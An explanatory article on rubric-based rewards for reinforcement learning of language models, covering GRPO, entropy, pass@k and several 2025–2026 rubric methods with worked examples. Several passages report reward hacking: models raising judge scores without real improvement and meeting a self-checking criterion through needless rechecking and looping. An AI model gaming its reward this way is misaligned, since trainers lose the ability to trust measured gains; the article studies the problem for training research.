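# Rubric-based rewards for reinforcement learning of language model reasoning

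## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and the measures used to watch it

A rubric-based reward is a way of scoring a language model's answers during training when no program can check whether they are right. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for each question, a judge (another language model) scores every answer against the list, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method grew out of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can do the scoring, and it keeps nearly all of the earlier techniques.

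Reinforcement learning lets a system act, scores what it did, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A language model acts by writing tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Researchers call the model in this role a policy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes this process in the field's standard terms: the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. A rollout is one complete response drawn from the policy during training. The base model is the policy before the training in question began.

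### Rewards that a program can check

The simplest reward is pass or fail. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a fixed function that returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave training on such rewards its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier practice used a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. RLVR replaces it with a verification function.

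In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek used automatic checks to reward a model for correct answers. The model had to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A model trained this way, with no human-written solutions to imitate, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The same concern applies to rubric-based rewards, because the judge that reads the rubric is also a neural network.

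A model gets a verifiable reward only at the end of its response. The DeepSeek model could write up to 32,768 tokens, later 65,536, before it got a score. Training therefore needs a rule for using that one score to adjust thousands of separate token choices.

### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward, and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and instead samples several answers to the same question, then compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

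A step begins with a prompt and a group of G rollouts: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The reward function scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every rollout:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one rollout in sixteen is correct, it gets about +3.87 and each wrong one about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect on the update. Another benefit of the scheme, according to Verma (2026) in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, is that comparing rollouts within a group cancels out the question's difficulty, because they all answer the same question.

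Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, which is a crude way to assign credit. If a solution contains a mistake midway, then a correction and the right answer, the mistake is reinforced as much as the correction.

The last part of the step updates the model. For each token, the algorithm computes an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The two probabilities can differ because trainers make several updates from each batch, since generating rollouts is the slow part of training. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, with one update for each. The ratio is 1 for every token in the first mini-batch, but by the sixteenth the policy has been updated fifteen times and the rollouts are slightly out of date.

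GRPO multiplies the ratio by the advantage and limits how much the product can grow. The quantity it tries to raise, averaged over all tokens, is

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest edge of it, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote it, in a rollout that did well. Raising its probability to 0.11 improves the objective, and so does raising it to 0.12. Beyond 0.12 the ratio exceeds 1.2, the clipped term takes over, and there is nothing more to gain. For a token in a bad rollout the push downwards stops at 0.08. The "min" makes the limit one-sided: if other updates have carried the probability the wrong way, the full correction still applies.

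*DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that because the band is proportional to a token's probability, a single batch can make a likely token near-certain but can barely raise an unlikely one. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it is clipped. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1.

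Use of the clip varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and the clip had no effect. For the first reinforcement learning stage of its finished model, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which lets a probability grow elevenfold. It reported that low values cut off the learning signal for many tokens and high ones risk instability. Many versions of GRPO also subtract a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard score of how far apart two probability distributions are. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the ground that long reasoning takes a model far from its starting point anyway.

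### Groups in which every reward is equal

If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so Verma's code adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Each ratio is multiplied by an advantage of zero, so the group has no effect on the model apart from any drift penalty.

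Groups in which every answer is correct become more common as the model improves. *DAPO* tracked this rise during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the update noisier. Its dynamic sampling method generates more groups than the batch needs and discards those with an accuracy of exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers added their techniques one at a time, this one gave the largest gain, from 42 to 50 points on AIME 2024. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes the same filter and gives the same reason for it. The filter keeps the batch full, but it doesn't help the model learn from the prompts it discards.

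This is a loss when the whole group is wrong. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a group of 16 rollouts will be all wrong about 85% of the time. At one success in a thousand, the figure is 98%. So the problems the model could learn most from usually contribute nothing. Verma reports a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not yet make a gradable attempt at the task.

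A rubric is a way to write a reward that gives partial credit, which can separate one failure from another. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria for a given prompt, with a reward that adds up the weighted scores. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky turns red at sunset. The rubric might require the answer to say that air scatters blue light more than red (weight 5), to say that light from a low sun crosses more air (weight 3), and to avoid unexplained jargon (weight 1). The judge scores each item separately. An answer that meets the first and last items earns 6 of 9 points and one that meets only the last earns 1, whereas a strict pass-or-fail check would give both zero.

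### On-policy, off-policy and offline

Rollouts are on-policy when the current policy generated them from the prompt alone. Yue and colleagues stress that PPO and similar algorithms learn only from these samples, by raising the likelihood of correct ones and lowering that of incorrect ones. The method can therefore strengthen only what the model already writes at least occasionally.

The line between on-policy and off-policy training is a little blurry in practice because training reuses batches. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, use "strict on-policy" only for training with one update per batch. They call the usual arrangement, which is eight updates per batch in their experiments, approximately on-policy.

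Off-policy rollouts may come from another model, or from the same model given extra information. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) uses the second kind. The policy first fills all but one place in the group with answers to the question alone. If the best answer still fails any rubric item, the model revises it with the failed items in view, and the revision joins the group for the update. Such a rollout can be much better than anything the policy would have produced unaided. For the same reason, the policy may give it a very low probability when it sees the prompt alone, so the importance ratio needs more care than it does with slightly stale rollouts.

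The word "offline" has two uses. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed dataset and collects no new data. Preference methods such as direct preference optimization work this way; Pan and colleagues note that they depend on fixed pairs of responses and do not adapt as the model changes. Offline guidance uses material prepared before training begins, here the rubrics. The policy still generates new rollouts throughout training, and the rubrics influence which ones it generates.

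### Policy entropy

Since on-policy training feeds on the model's own variety, researchers want to know whether the variety is lasting. The measure they watch most during training is entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) writes it out as a sum over the vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that the policy gives to token a at that point in the text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

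If a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.25 to the entropy and each of the others contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.23, for a total of about 0.94 nats. If training pushes the probabilities to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to about 0.17 nats. With four tokens, entropy can range from zero, when one token is certain, to 1.39 nats, when all four are equally likely. The exponential of the entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, which is about 2.6 for 0.94 nats and 1.2 for 0.17 nats.

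Policy entropy averages this quantity over the tokens of each response, and then over responses and prompts. Real values are lower than in the toy example. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, its entropy started at roughly 0.25 nats. Even before training, the model put nearly all its probability on a single token at most positions. Entropy then fell almost to zero during training, which researchers call entropy collapse.

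*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that a high-entropy policy spreads its probability more widely and produces more varied responses, while a low-entropy policy is almost deterministic. This matters for GRPO because if the policy answers a question in nearly the same way sixteen times, the sixteen rewards will tend to be the same, and a group with identical rewards provides no learning signal. *DAPO* reports that entropy dropped quickly in early runs and the responses within some groups became nearly identical. Recording entropy takes little extra compute because the model already calculates the probabilities, so a trainer can track it at every step.

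### Pass@k

Entropy describes how widely the model spreads its choices, regardless of whether they lead to a correct answer. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. With larger k, problems that the model solves only occasionally count more toward the score.

The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k responses and see whether any passes, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, instead drew a larger number n of responses, counted the c correct ones, and computed

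pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no correct response. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 selections, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain no correct response, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. A benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its problems.

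Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@5 directly from the observed success rate, here 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, gives a biased estimate. If the model's true success rate is 0.2, the true pass@5 is also 0.67. But over many batches of ten responses, the direct calculation averages only 0.59, because c varies from batch to batch and the formula is curved. The combinatorial estimate averages 0.67, though any one batch may give a higher or lower value, and the batch with two successes gives a higher one.

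Repeated sampling can greatly increase the share of problems a model solves. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities before sampling. For a model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps over a hundred attempts, but a single attempt should stay close to the model's best guess.

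Researchers treat pass@k at large k as a sign of exploration, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to measure exploration directly. Yue and colleagues use it to estimate the reasoning boundary, the set of problems that a model can solve within a large but feasible number of attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two test problems 20% of the time, so its pass@1 is 0.2 and its pass@20 is about 0.99. If training makes it solve the first problem every time and the second never, pass@1 rises to 0.5 while pass@20 falls to 0.5. Average accuracy (pass@1) alone would not show that the model can no longer solve the second problem.

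Pass@k requires a way to recognise a correct response among the k. A fine-tuned version of Codex produced a working program within 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability, without running the tests, it worked for 44.5%. Open-ended tasks have no tests to run and often no single correct response, so researchers cannot compute pass@k. They can instead report a Best-of-N score, which is the highest mark the judge gives to any of N sampled responses. If the judge's marks are sound, a rise in that score suggests that the model's best attempts have improved.

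## How Rubrics as Rewards turns a checklist into a training signal

Researchers trained language models with written criteria before the term "rubric rewards" was in use. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) gave a model a short list of principles. The model used them to criticise and revise its own answers, then to compare pairs of answers, and its choices became the preference data for reinforcement learning. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI broke a safety policy into short statements about an answer, such as that a refusal judges the user. A language model graded each statement, and the weighted grades became part of the reward. Both methods applied the same list to every prompt of a given kind.

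Lists of grading criteria written for a single prompt became common in 2025, first for evaluating models. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, contains 5,000 health conversations and about 48,000 criteria, all written by physicians. In July 2025, in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write a checklist for each instruction by considering how sample responses could fail. They then used the checklist scores to pick better and worse examples for preference training. In the same month, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI used the score on each prompt's own rubric directly as the reward in GRPO, without preference pairs.

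### Writing the rubrics

Physicians are expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical questions, and its o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. For each question, the model received a reference answer, which stood in for an expert's knowledge. It was told to write 7 to 20 criteria and usually wrote close to 7, with an average of 7.5 in both sets.

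Each criterion has to include the information a judge needs to apply it without looking anything up. For example, a criterion could require the answer to name a non-contrast CT scan as the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter. "Names the right scan" would be too vague, because the judge might not be able to tell which scan is right.

The model also gives each criterion one of four labels. Essential criteria are facts or safety checks without which the answer is invalid. Important criteria cover key reasoning and completeness, and Optional ones cover style or extra depth. Pitfall criteria describe common mistakes on that question. In the medical set, 31% of the criteria are Essential, 34% Important, 22% Optional and 13% Pitfall. The model also proposes a numerical weight for each criterion, but the experiments used a fixed weight for each label instead: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important,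 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall.

### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways to turn a rubric into a single number. In explicit aggregation the judge decides on each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts every reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

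One published medical example shows how the formula works. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. His full deficit is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting it too fast is risky, so the reference answer is about 150 mEq. Suppose a model calculates the deficit correctly but then recommends giving all 780 mEq.

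| Criterion (shortened) | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | no |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 | no |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | Important | 0.7 | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 0.7 | yes |
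| Notes that the deficit calls for caution | Optional | 0.3 | no |
| Does not overlook the danger of rapid correction | Pitfall | 0.9 | no |

The answer earns 2.4 of 5.3, or 0.45, for advice that could harm the patient.

Gunjal and colleagues explain that they word pitfalls positively, so that a good answer meets them and earns their weight. But the pitfall in the last row reads "Does not mention the risks" of rapid correction. A judge that took those words literally would mark the item as met because the answer omits the warning, and the reward would rise to 0.62. The instructions for the rubric-writing model specify this wording with a negative weight, but the training formula uses a positive weight.

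Implicit aggregation leaves the arithmetic to the judge:

reward = f(prompt, answer, rubric)

The judge f reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose the weights, and the judge can give a low rating for a fatal error whatever else the answer gets right. A group of 16 rollouts needs only 16 ratings, whereas judging each item separately would take about 120 verdicts for a rubric of average length. However, nobody can see how the judge weighed one item against another.

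The verifiable reward is a special case of the explicit formula. If a rubric's only criterion is that the final answer matches the known answer, and that criterion has weight 1, the formula reduces to the pass-or-fail reward. In practice, a program performs that one check, whereas a language model judges the criteria in an ordinary rubric and sometimes gets them wrong.

### Partial credit when every answer is wrong

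Partial credit matters most in the all-wrong groups from which an outcome check teaches the model nothing. Take a problem with a rubric of five equally weighted criteria, one of which is a correct final answer. The policy writes eight solutions and all of them end in the wrong answer, so an outcome check scores each one 0. The rubric scores are

0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8

The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.19, so the best solution gets an advantage of about +1.8, those at 0.6 get +0.77, those at 0.4 get −0.26 and those at 0.2 get −1.29. Training can now favour the higher-scoring solutions. If the other four criteria describe real steps towards the solution, such as setting up the right equation, the policy will take those steps more often, and a correct final answer may start to appear among its samples.

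The solution that scores 0.8 is still wrong, and its advantage of +1.8 also reinforces the tokens that state the wrong answer. A correct solution would get about the same advantage under an outcome check if two in eight were correct, so the update doesn't distinguish the best solution in a bad group from a correct one.

Giving the final answer more weight doesn't help here. All eight solutions fail that criterion, so it adds zero to each score and drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean. A larger weight also increases the total weight that every score is divided by, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels this. When every solution in a group is wrong, the model learns only from the other criteria. A heavier weight does help when at least one solution is correct, because it can guarantee that a correct solution outranks a well-presented wrong one. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*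 gives factual criteria priority in its reward, and other researchers score each reasoning step separately so that a sound step and a bad conclusion can receive different advantages.

Standardising the rewards also magnifies small errors by the judge. If all eight solutions deserve 0.4 but the judge wrongly passes one extra criterion for one of them, that solution gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. That +2.65 is larger than the advantage the best solution received above.

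### The experiment and its results

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for 300 steps of GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt. The judge was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model that later work found to be a weak judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

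Rubrics as Rewards compares the two kinds of aggregation with three simpler rewards. For the direct Likert reward, the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10 with no further guidance. For the reference Likert reward, the judge also receives the reference answer. The third reward uses the same rubric for every prompt, and its four general criteria include that the answer is concise and contains no factual errors.

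Implicit aggregation did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over the direct Likert reward of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. A relative gain of 31% would raise a score of 25 to about 33. Implicit aggregation had only a small advantage over the reference Likert reward. The fixed general rubric did worse than rubrics written for each question. The researchers attribute this to the general rubric missing what a particular question requires and where answers to it usually go wrong.

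The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller than the gain on HealthBench but more trustworthy. On HealthBench, gpt-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the final answers, so part of the gain could come from learning to write what gpt-4o-mini scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the gain there doesn't depend on a judge's assessment of the writing. It also shows that training on written explanations helped with picking the correct option.

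A further experiment varied the judge used in training. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the rubric reward led to a score of 27.9% and the direct Likert reward to 25.3%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the scores were 26.7% and 22.0%, the widest gap of the four judges tested. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small judges most, because they break a hard assessment into simple ones. The pattern is uneven, though, since the scores with a 14-billion-parameter judge were almost equal, at 25.0% and 24.9%.

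### How much comes from the reference answer

HealthBench already has rubrics written by physicians, so Gunjal and colleagues could compare human-written rubrics with machine-written ones. They set aside 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others.

| Training method | Score on the 1,000 test prompts |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers (supervised fine-tuning) | 20.4% |
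| Direct Likert reward | 23.9% |
| Reference Likert reward | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

The best rubrics beat the direct Likert reward by 12 points. Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric accounts for 7.8 of those points, and turning that answer into a list of criteria adds the other 4.2. So about two thirds of the improvement came from giving the judge expert information and one third from the rubric format.

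Rubrics written without reference answers beat the reference Likert reward by 0.3 points, yet Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric variant "significantly surpasses" it. Their table gives no error margins, and other results in the paper suggest that 0.3 points is well within the noise. A separate table on rubric design lists 37.2% for what appears to be the same set-up that scored 35.9% above: the same base model, the same number of training prompts, and rubrics by o3-mini with reference answers. If the set-ups do match, results can differ by more than a point without any meaningful difference in method. The 1.1-point lead of machine-written rubrics over the physicians' own is just as uncertain, and the researchers sensibly call those two comparable.

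A comparison of seven rubric sources supports the same conclusion. When models wrote rubrics without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to the best score, 34.2%. Rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 31.1%, slightly below the reference Likert reward, though with a somewhat larger training set. Rubrics from the 7-billion-parameter version led to 31.9%. A stronger rubric writer seems to help a little, but none made up for the lack of reference answers, which raised the score with o3-mini's rubrics to 35.9% when they were included.

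Removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The breadth of the rubric therefore did more for training than the exact weights. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because another model's mistakes are hard to predict, so the pitfalls a model writes rarely apply. The confusing wording of some pitfalls may be another reason. The researchers also call fixed weighted sums brittle and suggest learning the weights instead.

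### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

A weighted sum has the further drawback that it discards information. Two answers that each meet two of three equally weighted criteria get the same reward, whichever two they are. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a remedy from educational testing. Item response theory gives each exam question a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. The researchers, at Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, treat each criterion as a question and each rollout as a candidate:

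P(answer meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

Here z is the quality of the answer, bⱼ is the difficulty of the criterion and aⱼ is its discrimination. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half where quality equals difficulty. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts on an answer, given a prior that quality is normally distributed around zero.

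Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each has a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a variance of 1. An answer that misses only the hardest criterion gets a reward of 0.34, while one that misses only the easiest gets 0.25. An answer that meets only the hardest criterion gets −0.25, while one that meets only the easiest gets −0.34. The weighted sum would give both answers in each pair the same reward.

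The difficulty and discrimination of a new rubric's criteria are not known in advance, so a separate network predicts them from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The network is updated after every training step to fit the latest verdicts, because criteria become easier as the policy improves.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GPT-5.5 as the judge and measured the share of criteria that its answers met, averaged over four datasets. The model trained on the weighted sum met 73.4% of the criteria, and the model trained on the new reward met 75.1%. The model trained on the new reward also scored 1.7 points higher on the weighted sum itself, even though the other model had trained on it. The benefit did not carry over to other models. The new reward scored 0.2 points lower than the weighted sum on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had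 a single training run, so the 1.7-point gains could partly reflect luck.

The reduction in judging looks more useful. In the groups that Yazdani and colleagues examined, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every rollout, yet judging them takes as much work as judging any others. The fitted model can estimate which criterion would be most informative about the current rollouts, so that the judge can assess it next. With only half the criteria judged, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with all criteria judged. Each training step took 24% to 29% less time on the medical and science datasets.

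The approach assumes that all the criteria in a rubric measure one underlying quality. A rubric with criteria for both brevity and full detail breaks that assumption, since answers that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. The method also replaces the rubric author's weights with weights based on how much each criterion reveals about overall quality. A criterion for a rare but serious safety failure may therefore get very little weight.

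### Leaving out criteria that the judge can't apply consistently

Both kinds of reward so far are calculated as if every verdict were reliable. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, ask whether the judge would give the same verdict twice. Suppose 8 of 16 answers meet one criterion and the judge recognises them every time, while a second criterion is so vague that the judge's verdicts are effectively random. After one round of judging, both criteria may show eight passes and eight failures. GRPO will then turn both sets of verdicts into advantages of the same size, although only the first set separates good answers from bad.

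Repeating the verdicts tells the two apart. Yin and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Tencent, ask the judge five times about every answer and criterion. They define the reliability of a criterion as

reliability = B / (B + W/K)

where B is the variance between answers in their true chance of passing, W is the variance of the judge's verdicts on one and the same answer, and K is the number of repeats. The vague criterion above has a B of zero, so its reliability is zero, and the clear one has a W of zero, so its reliability is 1. With 16 answers the estimate is rough. The method therefore computes the probability that reliability is at least one half, and drops the criterion for the whole group if that probability is below 0.55. The remaining criteria keep their original weights. Criteria with very large weights always stay, which protects the safety requirements that a purely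 statistical filter might discard.

The filter raised the average score on five test sets in medicine, law, finance and other professional fields from 30.62% to 33.71% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 43.85% to 47.51% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The lower score in each pair is from the explicit weighted sum, which also used five verdicts per criterion, so the gain doesn't come from averaging alone. The scores are means of three runs, and on HealthBench the smaller model's gain of 3.5 points is several times the spread between runs.

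The filter's benefit depends on its threshold. At 0.40 instead of 0.55, the filter removed 1.6% of the criteria on HealthBench and raised the score only slightly, from 46.23% without filtering to 46.71%. At 0.70 it removed 26%, and the score fell to 44.62%. Removing criteria at random, at the same rate as the 0.55 filter, gave 43.09%, so the benefit also depends on which criteria the filter removes.

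Yin and colleagues also had human experts check the verdicts. With the open model gpt-oss-120b as judge, agreement with the experts on law and finance tasks rose from 72% to 96%. The filter as described dropped only about 15% of the verdicts, too few to explain that rise unless something else also changed. A blind comparison of the trained models is more convincing. On 100 HealthBench questions, experts preferred the answer from the model trained with the filter 72 times and the answer from the model trained without it 9 times, with 19 ties. On 100 law and finance tasks, the counts were 79 and 18, with 3 ties.

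How much a trainer needs such a filter depends on the judge. Yin and colleagues classed more than 40% of criteria as unstable during training on HealthBench. Yazdani and colleagues, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, found that individual verdicts differed from the majority of three only 1.3% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but Yin and colleagues also found wide differences between judges in their own tests. When they graded 100 fixed answers four times each, GPT-6 Astra gave 76 of them the same total every time, while DeepSeek 4.1 Flash did so for only 40. Making the judge deterministic doesn't solve the problem. It made the verdicts more stable but lowered agreement with experts by more than 15%, and repeated grading can't reveal errors that a judge makes consistently.

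### Rubric rewards in released models

Several developers report training released models with rubrics, though their methods differ from the one Gunjal and colleagues tested. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with over a trillion parameters that acts as its own judge on tasks such as creative writing. It compares pairs of its own answers using core rubrics that express the developer's values, rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of instruction. During training, the developers kept updating the judge on problems with checkable answers to ground its judgments in objective results. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, is closer to Gunjal and colleagues' design. For general tasks, its reward model scores each answer against a rubric specific to the prompt, while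 reasoning tasks keep their rule-based rewards. *DR Tulu* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the explicit formula to a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Its judge can award half marks on a criterion, and the rubrics change during training. Tencent and Microsoft staff took part in the 2026 work on reliability and item response theory, but those experiments trained small open models from other companies, so they provide little evidence of how either company trains its own.

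## Scoring individual reasoning steps against a rubric

A rubric can show a judge which step of a solution is wrong, but combining the verdicts into a single score discards that information, and GRPO then gives good and bad steps the same credit. To measure how often this happens, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model judge each step of about 1,000 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The judge marked 18.2% of the steps as wrong in solutions with a correct final answer, and 49.9% as right in solutions with a wrong one.

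The 49.9% figure depends on a lenient definition of a correct step. The judge was told to assume that all earlier steps were correct, so a valid deduction from a false result counts as correct. The figure would be lower if steps built on an error got no credit.

Xie and colleagues also blame response-level scores for needless self-checking. If a criterion rewards visible checking, a model can meet it by rechecking finished work. On AIME 2025, a model trained with a response-level rubric score wrote an average of 25.4 self-correcting phrases per response, such as "Wait, no", compared with 0.9 before training. It looped in 48.1% of its responses, for example by starting again from Step 1 or repeating whole paragraphs. But the untrained model looped more often, in 56.8% of responses, so rubric training changed the form of the looping more than its frequency. The comparison also lacks a looping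 rate for a model trained on final answers alone, which would be needed to attribute the looping to the rubric.

### Process reward models

Researchers rewarded individual reasoning steps before they used rubrics to score them. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in model-written mathematics solutions, then trained a network, called a process reward model, to predict the labels. Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with automatic ones in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). A model continues from each step several times, and the step's label depends on how often the continuations reach the known answer.

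Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that such a score only measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, so a mistaken step can score well if the model often recovers from it. They also tested how well process reward models find the first error in a solution. One of the best models, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3 on an older benchmark but 37.3 on their harder one, where random guessing would score 50.

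A written criterion specifies what the judge should look for in a particular problem, and a person can read and correct it. It also needs no step labels, whereas the Qwen process reward models took 860,000 training examples, according to *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at spotting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A scorer with a rubric for each problem got an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for a process reward model and 0.55 for a judge with only a general list of error types. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rubric scorer's lead may come from its training on marks by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

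### How a rubric item becomes a token's reward

Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), a method that Xie and colleagues propose, requires the model to write its solution under numbered step headings. The rubric has three types of item. A SUGGEST item describes a key step of the standard solution, a PITFALL item describes a known mistake, and a BONUS item describes an optional insight, such as a much shorter derivation. For every item, the judge reports whether it applies and which step it concerns. Unlike Gunjal and colleagues' pitfalls, a PITFALL item applies when the model makes the mistake, and the model then loses points.

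The SUGGEST items in a rubric share 0.8 points, the BONUS items share 1.0 and the PITFALL items share −1.0, so a longer list can't earn more than a short one. The algorithm adds up the points for each step, then compares the total with the same step in the other rollouts:

step reward = (points for step k − group mean for step k) / group standard deviation for step k

Every token in the step then gets

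token advantage = outcome advantage + step reward

The outcome advantage is the usual GRPO value, based almost entirely on whether the final answer is correct. If every answer in the group is wrong, the step rewards can still separate better steps from worse ones.

The method matches steps across rollouts by number alone. If step 2 is algebra in one rollout and a restatement of the problem in another, the method still compares the two.

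### A four-step solution with one error

One of the published rubrics is for this problem: add up 1/(2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all triples of non-negative whole numbers a, b and c whose sum is even. Its four SUGGEST items match the four steps of a neat solution:

1. Write the sum as (S₀ + S₁)/2, where S₀ covers all triples and S₁ is the same sum with a minus sign on the odd ones, so that the odd terms cancel.
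2. Calculate S₀ = 15/4.
3. Calculate S₁ = 5/12.
4. Combine them to get 25/12.

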